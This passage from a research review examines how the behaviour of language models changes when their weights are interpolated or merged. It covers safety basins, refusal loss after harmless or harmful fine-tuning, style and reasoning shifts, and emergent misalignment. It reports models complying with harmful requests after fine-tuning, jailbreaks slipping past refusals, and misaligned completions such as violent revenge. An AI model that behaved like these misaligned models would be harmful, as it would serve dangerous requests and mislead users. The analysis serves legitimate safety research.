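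The step also depends on how one scores the model. Chen and colleagues found basins in Qwen2.5-7B when they marked each response as right or wrong, or safe or unsafe. They estimated with 99% confidence that, at one small noise level, over 90% of random directions leave the model's AdvBench score unchanged. But when they scored the model by the probabilities it assigned to given answers, the curve was smooth. The basin also varied with model size, as the version with half a billion weights had no clear basin and the 32-billion version's was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion version's.

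Chen and colleagues argue that the basin is more than an effect of thresholds, because the wording of responses often changes inside it while the final answer stays correct. This is good evidence that the model's behaviour changes within the basin, but it doesn't rule out a threshold for refusals. The refusal log-odds could fall steadily across the basin without changing the result of a greedy test until they crossed zero. Chen and colleagues themselves suggest that only a model's confidence may change inside the basin.

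If so, the steep edge means that most of the prompts switch at nearly the same point. A small result from Peng and colleagues also suggests a threshold. They tested six jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, that had previously worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Four worked on the unchanged model. Adding a little noise to the weights made the model noticeably safer against the six jailbreaks, although the same model refuses plain harmful requests throughout its basin. The jailbreaks may have barely got the model to comply, so a small change was enough to make it refuse again. With only six prompts, however, a different outcome on one of them moves the success rate by 17 percentage points.

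The system prompt can also change the result, even if the weights stay the same. Peng and colleagues score a basin by averaging how far the harm rate is below 100% across the noisy models. Removing the default system prompt from an early Mistral model cut this score from 74.1 to 20.8.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used the same score to study fine-tuning on harmless data. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 3,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, chosen for having the largest gradients and so the strongest effect on the weights. The model's harm rate on AdvBench rose from 2.1% to 18.4%, while its basin score fell from 78.5 to 48.8. The fine-tuned model still refused most requests, but much less noise was enough to make it stop refusing. Two models with similar harm rates could therefore have very different margins of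 safety, and so behave differently when merged with a third.

### Toxicity and hazardous knowledge between base and instruction-tuned models

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged instruction-tuned models with their pre-trained bases to reduce the overconfidence that instruction tuning had caused, and this worked. To check how merging affected safety, they tested Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B at every tenth of the path. They used ToxiGen, a test about hateful statements on which a higher score is safer, and WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge.

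The table converts their results so that α is the base model's share. The last two columns come from their other tests of Gemma. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, here on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

| α | ToxiGen, Gemma | ToxiGen, Qwen | Instruction following, Gemma | Calibration error, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.4 | 82.8 | 77.1 | 0.533 |
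| 0.1 | 58.2 | 58.1 | 76.2 | 0.430 |
| 0.2 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 67.1 | 0.395 |
| 0.3 | 54.6 | 58.3 | 55.5 | 0.352 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.5 | 47.5 | 0.265 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 58.0 | 35.5 | 0.173 |
| 1 | 43.2 | 60.3 | 19.4 | 0.024 |

About two thirds of Gemma's fall on ToxiGen, and all of Qwen's, happened in the first tenth of the path. Llama 2 showed the reverse, with a harm rate that hardly moved near the chat model. Gemma's instruction-following score dropped by less than one point over the same stretch, so it had not suddenly turned into its base model at α = 0.1. After that point, the calibration error fell in nearly equal steps, roughly as one would expect if the model's probabilities move steadily along the path while its top answers flip at particular points.

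The sharp drop may be weak evidence about harmful behaviour. Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as measuring generative toxicity, but in the standard version of the evaluation software they used, the model judges whether a given statement is hateful, and the more probable of "yes" and "no" counts as its answer. A lower score then means that the model is worse at recognising hateful statements, which is different from writing them. From α = 0.5 onwards, Gemma's score stays within 0.1 of 43.2, which would happen if the model gave the same answer to nearly every statement. A modest general shift towards one answer could change the model's answers to many statements at once and produce the early drop.

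This test uses only the more probable answer, so it too can detect only a switch by prompt. The recorded probabilities would be more informative because they would show how each statement's log-odds changed with α.

Hu and colleagues conclude that no merged model was less safe than the base model, but their figures contain small exceptions. Qwen's ToxiGen score fell to 57.8 at α = 0.6, 2.5 points below the base model. On WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge, the base Qwen scored 60.8 and the instruction-tuned version 58.4, but the merged model reached 62.5 at α = 0.3. The two Gemma models being merged scored 56.4 and 56.2, and the merged model peaked at 58.8. These WMDP rises resemble the accuracy gains that merging often brings on tests unrelated to safety. WMDP also doesn't test whether a model would refuse to share the dangerous knowledge it has.

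### Merging to undo the effects of harmless fine-tuning

Farn and colleagues used much closer endpoints, an aligned model and a copy fine-tuned on harmless data. They tested mixing weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and kept the one that did best on the new task. The table gives the share of 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI set that got a harmful response under greedy decoding, as classified by WildGuard, a model trained for that purpose.

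| Model and fine-tuning task | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 1.2% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, medical dialogue | 1.2% | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, programming | 1.2% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, tool use | 1.2% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical dialogue | 5.9% | 9.8% | 1.9% |
| Gemma-2B, medical dialogue | 3.0% | 7.0% | 4.6% |

The medical version of Llama-3-8B is the clearest case because its endpoints differ most. If harm rose linearly, the merged model's rate would be 20% at α = 0.5 and 8.7% at α = 0.2. The actual rate was 4.1%, so the curve must bend, with most of the increase near the fine-tuned end.

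The formula for the switching point predicts such a bend. Harmless fine-tuning may leave a model only slightly inclined to comply with a harmful request. Suppose the aligned model's refusal log-odds are 4.60, as in the first example prompt, and the fine-tuned model's are −0.5, so it refuses 38% of the time. The switching point is then 4.60/5.10 = 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the harmful model in that example. On this account, the merged model stays safe for most of the path because the fine-tuned model is only weakly harmful. The same remedy would work less well on a model deliberately trained to comply.

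The merging method also seemed to matter. On the medical task, two more elaborate methods left Llama-3-8B with harm rates of 24.3% and 23.4%. Each method used its own best mixing weight, so these rates may not show how the methods compare at equal α. But Farn and colleagues found that harm rose more slowly with α under plain averaging.

Unlike the other models, Llama-3.1-8B became safer than either parent when merged. The aligned model gave harmful responses to about 19 of 330 instructions, the fine-tuned model to about 32 and the merged model to 6. AdvBench showed the same pattern, with rates of 2.7%, 4.2% and 0.3%. This seems at first to conflict with the idea that each prompt's log-odds move steadily from one parent's value to the other's.

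The overall harm rate can dip midway between two parent models even if each prompt's refusal log-odds change at a constant rate, provided the parents fail on different prompts. Suppose one prompt has refusal log-odds of −0.5 in the aligned model and 3 in the fine-tuned one, and another prompt has these values reversed. Under greedy decoding, each parent complies with one of the two prompts. At the midpoint both prompts have log-odds of 1.25, so the merged model refuses both. Comparing the prompts on which each model failed would test this explanation. If the merged model refused many prompts to which both parents had given harmful responses, the explanation would be wrong, because the parents' log-odds would not predict those refusals.

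This experiment shares most of the blind spots of the Llama 2 one, but its judge, WildGuard, could have revealed a further pattern because it labels refusal and harm separately. A response labelled as both a refusal and harmful might well be a mixture of the two parents' behaviour. Farn and colleagues used only the harm label, so their total doesn't distinguish these responses from other harmful ones.

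### Scaling a safety update up and down

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, took the change in weights produced by safety training and added multiples of it, from 0 to 1.5, to the model from before that training. These multiples correspond to α values from 1 down to −0.5, where negative values go past the safety-trained model.

Jain and colleagues did this mainly with a toy transformer of about three million weights and an artificial language. Each input combines symbols for operations with a string of text to apply them to. Some combinations count as safe and others as unsafe, much as "design a cycle" differs from "design a bomb". Safety training taught the model to carry out safe instructions and to answer unsafe ones with only a special null symbol. They used three training methods and tested 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe inputs.

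The experiment tested whether the update acts mainly on unsafe inputs, and it reportedly does. After ordinary supervised training, the weakest of the three methods, moving the weights past those of the safety-trained model also made the toy model more resistant to jailbreak-like inputs, with little loss on safe ones. The other two methods gave no such benefit, so moving the weights further in the direction of safety training doesn't always make a model safer.

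Scoring the toy model doesn't require a judge, because every output token is either right or wrong. But the published score is the share of correct tokens, which can be the same whether the model switches between right and wrong responses or mixes right and wrong tokens within each response.

In real language models, Jain and colleagues measured internal activations instead of harm. As they moved from Llama-2-7B to its chat version in steps of a tenth, and then beyond it, the model's activations on safe and unsafe prompts grew further apart. Peng and colleagues had used the same two models and found a stretch near the chat model where the harm rate hardly changed. The two results fit an internal distinction that keeps growing after the harm rate under greedy decoding has levelled off. This evidence is only indirect, because the separation of activations is not the same as the refusal log-odds.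 Meta also did not release a version with only the instruction training, so Llama-2-7B-Chat differs from its base in both instruction training and safety training.

### Paths towards a model trained on harmful data

None of those less safe endpoints was trained to be harmful, which matters most for the pre-trained models. A base model continues text. It lacks the tendency to refuse requests, but it also lacks much of the tendency to answer them, as its repetition of the system prompt suggests. Both tendencies weaken along the path from an instruction-tuned model to its base, and Gemma's instruction-following score fell from 77 to 19. A response from a model halfway along might therefore be less harmful than expected simply because the model is worse at doing what the user asks. A harmful fine-tune, by contrast, normally still answers requests but changes which ones it answers.

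Peng and colleagues did measure one path of this kind. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised its harm rate on the 80 AdvBench requests to 100%; ten examples had raised it to 90%. A second copy, fine-tuned on the same 100 examples plus 100 safe ones, remained safe. They measured the harm rate across the plane containing all three models, which includes the direct path from the aligned model to the harmful one. They describe harm as rising quickly along that path, but they published the result as a three-dimensional surface, without the rate at each mixing weight. They used the same method as before, so the surface misses the same things.

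Chen and colleagues compared three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B. They moved the weights in the direction of each fine-tune and scaled the steps so that a given strength moved the weights the same distance for all three.

| Direction of fine-tuning | What happened to safety on AdvBench |
|---|---|
| The developer's own long-context version of the model | Held steady within a wide basin, as with random noise |
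| One pass through Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | Held steady within a narrower basin with a sharper edge |
| Ten training steps on AdvBench | Collapsed rapidly |

This comparison is the best evidence that the endpoint affects the shape of the curve, because all three paths used the same starting model, prompts and scoring. On the third path, scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up, so the model became less safe without a general loss of ability. It had quickly learned to begin responses with "Sure, here is", which fits the evidence that the opening often determines the rest of a response.

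Reading the third result as a curve for merged models has two problems. First, Chen and colleagues both trained and tested the model on AdvBench, so safety might collapse more slowly on requests the model had not seen. Second, the horizontal axis measures distance, not the harmful model's share. Ten training steps may move the weights only a very short way, so a collapse over that distance could still be a gradual change along the path from α = 0 to α = 1, or could happen entirely near one end. The scores are also averages of yes-or-no labels, with the usual limitations of such averages.

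### The gap in per-prompt data

None of these studies reports how responses to individual prompts change along the path or samples the same prompt repeatedly at each mixing weight. No one appears to have published either kind of data for a path from an aligned model to a harmful one.

Filling part of this gap would take little work. Testing 80 requests at 20 mixing weights takes 1,600 responses, and Peng and colleagues have released their code. Keeping each request's label, not just the total, would locate most switching points to within about 5% of the path. It would also show whether any request goes from refusal to compliance and back, which the overall rate may not show.

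## Writing style that shifts gradually and reasoning that stops abruptly

Researchers have interpolated between models that differ in harmfulness, writing style, personality, or whether they reason at length before answering. Style scores usually change gradually along the path between two models, while long reasoning can disappear within a fifth of the path. These cases suggest that a trait switches if one early choice settles it for the whole response, and blends if it depends on many small word choices.

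### Five kinds of writing style

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B towards each extreme of simplicity, formality, politeness, sentiment and humour. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a compact set of changes to add to them, called an adapter. Averaging the changes from two adapters gives the same model as averaging the full weights of the two fine-tuned models.

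At each mixing weight, the model wrote three continuations for each of 1,000 story prompts, and a classifier estimated the probability that each text had a given attribute, such as formality. The mean probability rose smoothly from one endpoint to the other for all five attributes. The rise was roughly linear for politeness, formality and simplicity, while sentiment and humour had flat stretches at one or both ends. The mixed models also stayed fluent, and their perplexity on Wikipedia text was between the endpoints' values or lower than both.

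As with the film reviews, a mean of 0.5 for formality could come from moderately formal texts or from a mix of extremes. The classifier also outputs the probability that a text is formal rather than how formal it is, so a mildly formal text could score 0.95 if it is clearly not informal. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis had three continuations per prompt and could have checked how scores varied within and between prompts, but they reported averages.

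A third possible explanation for the middle scores is that the midpoint model may be writing ordinary Llama 2 prose. Each endpoint is the original Llama 2 plus a change, and the midpoint contains half of each change. If the two changes partly cancel, the midpoint is close to the original model. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis found that interpolation generally brought the weights closer to those of the original model, which they expected to be fairly neutral on every attribute. This explanation wouldn't apply to interpolation between an aligned model and its own harmful fine-tune, because there the original model is the aligned endpoint.

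### Two ways of solving problems

Reasoning strategies also change gradually on average. In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a 7-billion-weight reasoning model on multiple-choice questions and another on questions with free-form answers. The multiple-choice version wrote concise answers and considered several approaches early on. The free-form version followed one approach and kept checking it, writing "wait" an average of 8.76 times per answer, compared with 1.89 for the multiple-choice version.

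The researchers merged the two models at various ratios and had a language model label each response on six two-way contrasts, such as top-down versus bottom-up. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the percentage of bottom-up responses fell steadily from nearly 85% to about 15% as the free-form model's share of the merge grew. The changes were more moderate on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

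Every response got one of two labels, so a figure of 50% means that half the responses were labelled bottom-up. The figure can't show whether individual responses mixed the two strategies, because the labelling model had to pick one label even for those that did. Counting the word "wait" at each merging ratio would be more informative, because a count can take intermediate values for a single response. Lee and colleagues report this count only for the two endpoints.

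The strategy may depend on the question. In three unmerged models, similar questions tended to get similar strategies, with an R² of 0.405. If merged models behave the same way, part of the gradual change on MATH-500 could come from models switching strategy at different mixing weights for different questions.

### A score of 78% Perceiving

Personality scores are even harder to interpret. *Fusian* (Chen and Pan, 2026) describes a system that sets a language model's personality to a requested percentage, such as "78% Perceiving". "Perceiving" comes from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a personality test that sorts people along four dimensions, one of which runs from Judging (organised) to Perceiving (spontaneous).

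Chen and Pan fine-tuned Qwen3-14B towards one trait at a time and saved an adapter after every training step. They then trained a small network to choose how much of each of ten saved adapters to mix for a given target. To measure the result, they had the model answer 50 questions on a five-point scale. A strong answer gives 2 points to the side it favours, a mild answer gives 1, and a neutral answer gives none. The score is

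100 × points for Perceiving / (points for Perceiving + points for Judging)

Very different sets of answers can therefore give the same score, as these invented examples show.

| Answers to the 50 questions | Score |
|---|---|
| 39 strongly Perceiving, 11 strongly Judging | 78% |
| 39 mildly Perceiving, 11 mildly Judging | 78% |
| 7 mildly Perceiving, 2 mildly Judging, 41 neutral | 78% |
| 50 mildly Perceiving | 100% |

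The last row is the purest example of the graded pattern, and it gets the maximum score. A model can score 78% only if some of its answers favour Judging. The percentage therefore measures how often and how strongly the answers fall on each side, not how moderate a typical answer is. Giving the model the same questionnaire 20 times would show whether the Judging answers always came from the same questions.

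The system's free text looks more like a true blend. Chen and Pan show its replies, at three settings between Thinking and Feeling, to a user who feels like a failure after a bad presentation. At 20% Feeling, the reply analyses what went wrong. At 80%, it offers sympathy and a hug. At 50%, it reassures the user and suggests taking a break before reviewing the performance. The 50% reply is moderate as a whole, but it could also be described as a sympathetic sentence followed by a practical one. For a trait like this, the graded pattern is hard to distinguish from a mixture within one response.

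Each set of adapters came from a single training run towards one trait, so these results don't describe a path between two opposed models. Even within a single run, the score didn't follow the weights closely. In one comparison, plain linear interpolation between the two adapters nearest the target missed it by 10.0 points on average, and the correlation between target and result was 0.53. The trained network missed by 5.0 points on average, with a correlation of 0.97.

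In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) steer a model's activations without changing its weights. A judge scores each response from 0 to 100 for a trait such as sycophancy, a scale that can register moderate answers, and they record the mean score at each steering strength. To get a mean of 60, they find the strength that produced it on ten calibration questions and apply that strength to ten new ones. For sycophancy in Qwen3-8B, targets of 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced means of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5.

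Jin and colleagues state that the target is a mean and that individual answers can deviate from it. Their printed examples look graded. When asked to agree that modern architecture lacks charm, the model calls the question nuanced at a target of 20, praises the question at 40, agrees at 60 and agrees emphatically at 80. But each example is a single response that they chose for readability. They generated ten responses to each question, so the spread of scores within each question would settle whether the model blends or switches on these traits. Even then, some middle scores could come from a judge that split its probability between high and low numbers, because each score is a probability-weighted average of the numbers the judge might have given.

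### Reasoning that stops within one step

Many developers release a reasoning model, which writes out long reasoning before its answer, alongside a model that answers briefly. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) interpolated between the two models in three such pairs. They then trained small "student" models on the solutions that each interpolated "teacher" wrote, to find out what remained in the students' weights once the teacher stopped reasoning at length. In the table, α is the short-answer model's share of the interpolated weights, and the percentages are the shares of responses containing the marker that ends a block of reasoning.

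| α | Pair A (Qwen, 1.5 billion weights) | Pair B (Qwen3, 4 billion) | Pair C (Llama, 8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 73% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 83% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 91% | 89% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 1% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In pairs A and B, the share falls by about 90 points in one step. In pair C, it falls by 62 points and then by 27. The small rises before the fall probably come from the 8,192-token limit. A response that hits the limit while still reasoning never reaches the closing marker, and this should happen less often as solutions get shorter.

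A gradual average can hide sudden switches on individual prompts, but an average this steep means that nearly all the problems stop getting long reasoning abruptly and at almost the same mixing weight. The formula for switching points allows this if both parents are extremely consistent. For pair B, the log-odds of reasoning would have to differ by about 35 between the parents, compared with about 8 for refusal in the earlier example. The reasoning model would then skip its reasoning about once in 10 million responses, and the short-answer model would reason about once in 100 million. Models with such fixed behavior could be that consistent, but the logits may also have changed nonlinearly.

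Kim and colleagues cite three earlier reports of similar jumps. By their account, *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), which used pairs B and C, found that a merged model almost entirely stops reasoning once the mixing weight passes a threshold that differs between pairs. They say that *Assembly of Experts* (2025) found behaviours in the merged Chimera models that jump with the mixing ratio, and that *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) found that accuracy and token use change abruptly within a narrow range.

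Pair A also changed gradually before the jump. The next table describes its solutions to 2,113 problems that the teachers solved at every mixing weight.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with the reasoning marker | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Words per solution | 1,348 | 679 | 289 |
| Reflective expressions such as "wait", per 1,000 words | 15.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Expressions of checking, per 1,000 words | 1.65 | 1.60 | 0.52 |
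| Attempts per solution | 4.65 | 1.39 | 1.01 |

At α = 0.2, solutions were half as long and used reflective expressions a third as often, yet nearly all still had the reasoning format. A mix of the parents' responses can't explain this. If 96% of solutions had kept their original length and 4% had shrunk to 289 words, the mean would have been about 1,306 words, but it was 679. The reasoning must have become shorter and less hesitant. Some solutions may have shrunk much more than others, but this is still better evidence of blending than any of the style or personality scores.

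The solutions to one vector problem show both changes. At α = 0 and α = 0.2, the solution begins "Okay, so I have this vector problem here", but it shortens from 4,866 tokens to 2,824. At α = 0.4, it begins "To find" and is 1,386 tokens long.

### A study that reported no switch

Kim and colleagues name one study that found no such switch, *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026). It describes accuracy and token use as changing smoothly along the path. But one of its two pairs is pair B, and its figures for that pair show the format disappearing over much the same range of α. These are the results on MATH-500, converted so that α is again the share of the short-answer model.

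| α | Responses that reason | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6,668 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 4,617 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 3,213 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 1,933 |
| 1 | 0% | 1,741 |

The two studies therefore agree more than their descriptions suggest. Average length fell smoothly because two changes overlapped. Between α = 0 and α = 0.3, every response still contained reasoning, but average length fell by 31%, which repeats the finding from pair A in a larger model. Above α = 0.3, a growing share of responses contained no reasoning. At α = 0.5, 72% of responses still kept the reasoning format. If these had matched the reasoning parent's average length and the rest had matched the other parent's, the overall mean would have been about 5,290 tokens. It was 3,213, so the responses that kept the reasoning format were also much shorter than the reasoning parent's.

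Yang and colleagues also found evidence of smooth change inside the model. They recorded its internal state at the marker that introduces reasoning, and the state's main direction of variation had a correlation of 0.974 with the mixing weight. But, as with the safety basin, a steady internal change can accompany a sudden change in behaviour.

In Yang and colleagues' results, the switching point depends on the problem. At the midpoint, α = 0.5, the 4-billion-weight model reasoned in 83% of its responses to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but in only 50% of those to the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. In the other pair, with 7 billion weights, the figures were 71% and 0%. Yang and colleagues sampled eight responses to each AIME problem but published only averages, so readers can't tell from the 50% whether the model always reasoned on some problems and never on others,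 or varied between responses to the same problem.

### One early choice or many small ones

A single word affects the rest of a response more when it begins a reasoning monologue than when it is part of a formal style. A response that opens with a monologue usually continues as one, just as a response that opens with a refusal usually refuses completely. But a writer who has just chosen "purchase" over "buy" can still choose an informal word in the next sentence.

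Suppose a response has 100 places where the model can pick a formal or an informal word, and at the midpoint each pick has a 50% chance of being formal. If the picks are independent, about 95% of responses will contain between 40 and 60 formal words. These responses are moderately formal, even though every pick follows one parent or the other. If a single pick determined the style of the whole response, every response would be entirely formal or entirely informal. In both cases, about half of the picks across many responses would be formal.

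Real word choices aren't independent, because a model generates each word from the text so far, and a formal opening makes formal wording more likely later. If any two picks in a response have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for effective sample size makes the 100 picks equivalent to about nine independent ones. The range that covers 95% of responses then widens to roughly 18 to 82 formal words. With a correlation of 1, the 100 picks are equivalent to a single pick. Blending and switching therefore differ by degree, which one could measure by counting formal words in many responses to the same prompt.

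The hypothesis predicts what individual responses look like, but it doesn't predict how steep the average curve is. Refusal is also usually decided early in the response, yet in the worked example both outcomes had at least a 10% chance over 54% of the interpolation path. For reasoning in pair B, a log-odds gap of 35 would shrink that range to about 13%. An early choice makes the average change abruptly only if the parents are very consistent and the prompts switch at similar points.

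### Cases that do not fit

Some one-word answers can blend two dispositions. *Interpolative Decoding* (Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues, 2025) gave one model two prompts, such as a description of an extraverted person and a neutral text, and combined the resulting next-token probabilities as the model answered a personality questionnaire on a five-point scale. Averaging the probabilities (linear pooling) tended to make the results jump between extremes. Contrastive decoding, which adds a multiple of the difference between the two distributions, changed the results more gradually.

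The pooling rule could cause this. Suppose one parent model assigns the answers 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.5, 0.35, 0.13, 0.019 and 0.001, and the other assigns the same probabilities in reverse order.

| Answer | Linear pool at α = 0.5 | Logarithmic pool at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

With greedy decoding, the linear pool jumps from 1 to 5 at α = 0.5. The logarithmic pool moves through every answer in turn, changing at α = 0.11, 0.34, 0.66 and 0.89. As in the earlier hedge example, a single choice can therefore produce a graded result if both parents assign a reasonably high probability to an intermediate option, a condition the hypothesis requires.

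The experiment is a looser test than the example. If the contrastive formula works on log-probabilities, as is usual, it is equivalent to logarithmic pooling only when its setting is between −1 and 0. Yeh and colleagues used settings from −10 to 0, so most of their range extrapolated beyond the second prompt instead of interpolating between the two prompts. They also mixed two prompts for one model, rather than the weights of two models.

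Traits that depend on many words can also change abruptly. In pair A, reflective expressions fell from 5.0 to 1.0 per 1,000 words in the same step that the reasoning format disappeared. These expressions occur mainly in the reasoning monologue, so most of them disappear with it. An early choice can limit the range of smaller choices that follow.

Kim and colleagues found a similar jump when they edited the students' weights. They took the part of the weight changes shared by students of the reasoning teachers and added it to students of the short-answer teachers. In pairs A and C, adding it at normal strength restored only 2% to 8% of the difference in reflective expressions near the start of a response, while doubling the strength restored 56% to 218%. In pair B, normal strength restored at least 46%. The addition also brought back the monologue-style opening, so one early choice might explain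 the jump. But most of the edited students produced repetitive text, and Kim and colleagues decided to count only early words after seeing this, so the result is weak evidence either way.

It is unclear whether the models blend sentiments or switch between them. The sentiment curve has flat stretches, which could mean that an early phrase often determines whether the whole text is positive, whereas the straighter line for formality suggests many separate choices. But a classifier's probability also flattens near 0 and 1, so the curve could be flat simply because the sentiment models are more extreme at the endpoints. Training may have made them so, since Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis trained the sentiment models for 20 passes through the data, compared with one for the other attributes.

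Some merged models adopt neither parent's format. The merged A.X K1 model, with its unclosed reasoning blocks, is one example, and the midpoint merge of the 7-billion-weight pair that Yang and colleagues tested may be another. On the 2024 AIME, the midpoint model never used the reasoning marker, yet its responses averaged 15,330 tokens, compared with 1,470 for the short-answer parent and 17,887 for the reasoning parent. It answered 20% of the questions correctly and was no more accurate than the short-answer parent, so the extra text may have been unmarked reasoning or mere repetition.

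The hypothesis predicts that a model between an aligned and a harmful parent will usually switch between refusing and complying, unless both parents often hedge. In the compliant responses, the amount of usable detail and number of warnings should change gradually, as the length of reasoning did in pair A. Researchers could test this by scoring only the compliant responses at each mixing weight. If those responses were as detailed at α = 0.3 as at α = 1, the prediction would be wrong.

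## Harmful models that misbehave only some of the time

Most of the worked examples assumed a harmful endpoint that complies with almost every harmful prompt. Fine-tuning directly on harmful requests and answers can produce such a model. But much of the research on harmful models concerns emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training, such as training on code with security flaws. Emergently misaligned models often answer normally. If the harmful endpoint is one of these models, a midpoint model that misbehaves only on some prompts, or in only some sampled answers to a prompt, may have inherited that pattern from the endpoint.

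### How often these models misbehave

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both the eight open-ended questions that most such studies use. A judge scored each answer for alignment from 0 to 100. The insecure-code model scored below 30 on 7.5% of its answers, compared with 0.2% for the secure-code model. The average score fell on all eight questions, but by very different amounts, as these five show.

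| Question | Insecure code | Secure code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is your wish? | 65.9 | 98.0 | 32.1 |
| Ruler of the world | 66.8 | 96.7 | 29.9 |
| Gender roles | 87.9 | 98.3 | 10.4 |
| I feel bored | 94.9 | 97.4 | 2.6 |
| Enough of my husband | 91.4 | 93.5 | 2.1 |

A gap of 32 points could mean that a third of the answers scored zero or that all of them became somewhat worse. The averages over all eight questions suggest a mixture. The insecure-code model averaged 84.1 and the secure-code model 95.7, a gap of 11.6 points. Answers below the cut-off would account for only about 7 of those points even if they all scored zero, so some answers above the cut-off must also have got worse, either a few by a lot or many by a little.

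The same calculation applies to a version of Llama-3.3-70B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a misalignment rate of 40.7% for this model and an average alignment score of 45.2, down from 98.7. If both figures are based on the same answers, the misaligned answers account for at most 40 of the 53.5 points lost.

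The rate also depends heavily on the questions. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the study that discovered emergent misalignment found a rate of 20% on the eight questions, which its authors had picked for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein's own insecure-code model still refused 98.1% of openly harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for the secure-code model. A merge of the insecure-code model and the original GPT-4o would probably show almost no harm on such requests at any mixing weight.

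The same training does not reliably produce the same result, either. Costa and Vicente also fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and asked it the same eight questions, but their model averaged 67.7 for alignment. Of the twelve open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, only two became misaligned in both of their training runs.

### Three completions for each of 240 prompts

Schreiber and Goldstein compared secure-code and insecure-code models on 240 unfinished sentences, 30 in each of eight categories such as deception, power seeking and self-preservation. One begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code continued with "end the friendship", while the insecure-code version described hunting the person down with a gun. They sampled completions at temperature 1, and a judge scored each one from 0 to 10.

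Three completions are too few to classify a single prompt, but the counts of harmful completions across 240 prompts could distinguish the two kinds of switch.

| Harmful completions out of three | Prompts, if each has a 20% chance | Prompts, if a fifth are always harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 123 | 192 |
| 1 | 92 | 0 |
| 2 | 23 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 48 |

The judge was consistent enough for the scores to reveal a graded pattern too, giving the same score 94% of the time when it re-rated a completion. Schreiber and Goldstein report averages and rates for whole models, not these counts. Anyone with the individual scores could work out the pattern without rerunning the models.

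### Where the misbehaviour is concentrated

Misaligned answers are more common on prompts that resemble the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 prompts that users had sent to chatbots and used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each prompt was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts tended to get more harmful responses. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73.

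That correlation is for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so individual prompts are harder to predict. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also used activations from before fine-tuning, but predicted alignment scores for individual questions, and its predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation in those scores. Some of the differences between prompts at the harmful endpoint are therefore systematic, and a merged model could inherit them.

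Small changes to a prompt also affect how harmful the responses are. Li and colleagues made 200 versions of each of the eight questions by adding random tokens at the end, and sampled 30 responses to each version. The average harm score, out of 100, had a spread of 52 to 74 points between versions, depending on the model. If this spread is the gap between the highest and lowest averages, some of it is chance. If the scores of single responses had a standard deviation of 30, the 200 averages would span about 30 points by chance alone. The rest is still large enough that an experimenter should give both endpoints and the midpoint model exactly the same text.

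Two fine-tunes with the same misalignment rate can also misbehave in different ways. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They scored each change on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. Of the pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates on the usual eight misalignment questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average rate of 0.00 on those questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18. A tester who used only those questions would think such an endpoint was harmless.

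### Variation between characters and between repeats

Costa and Vicente gave a moral questionnaire to models playing 100 characters, with ten repeats. After the models were fine-tuned on insecure code, the differences between characters' average ratings grew by 70% on average across four model families. Their measure of repeatability, one divided by the average standard deviation of the ten repeats, fell by 75%, so the standard deviation roughly quadrupled.

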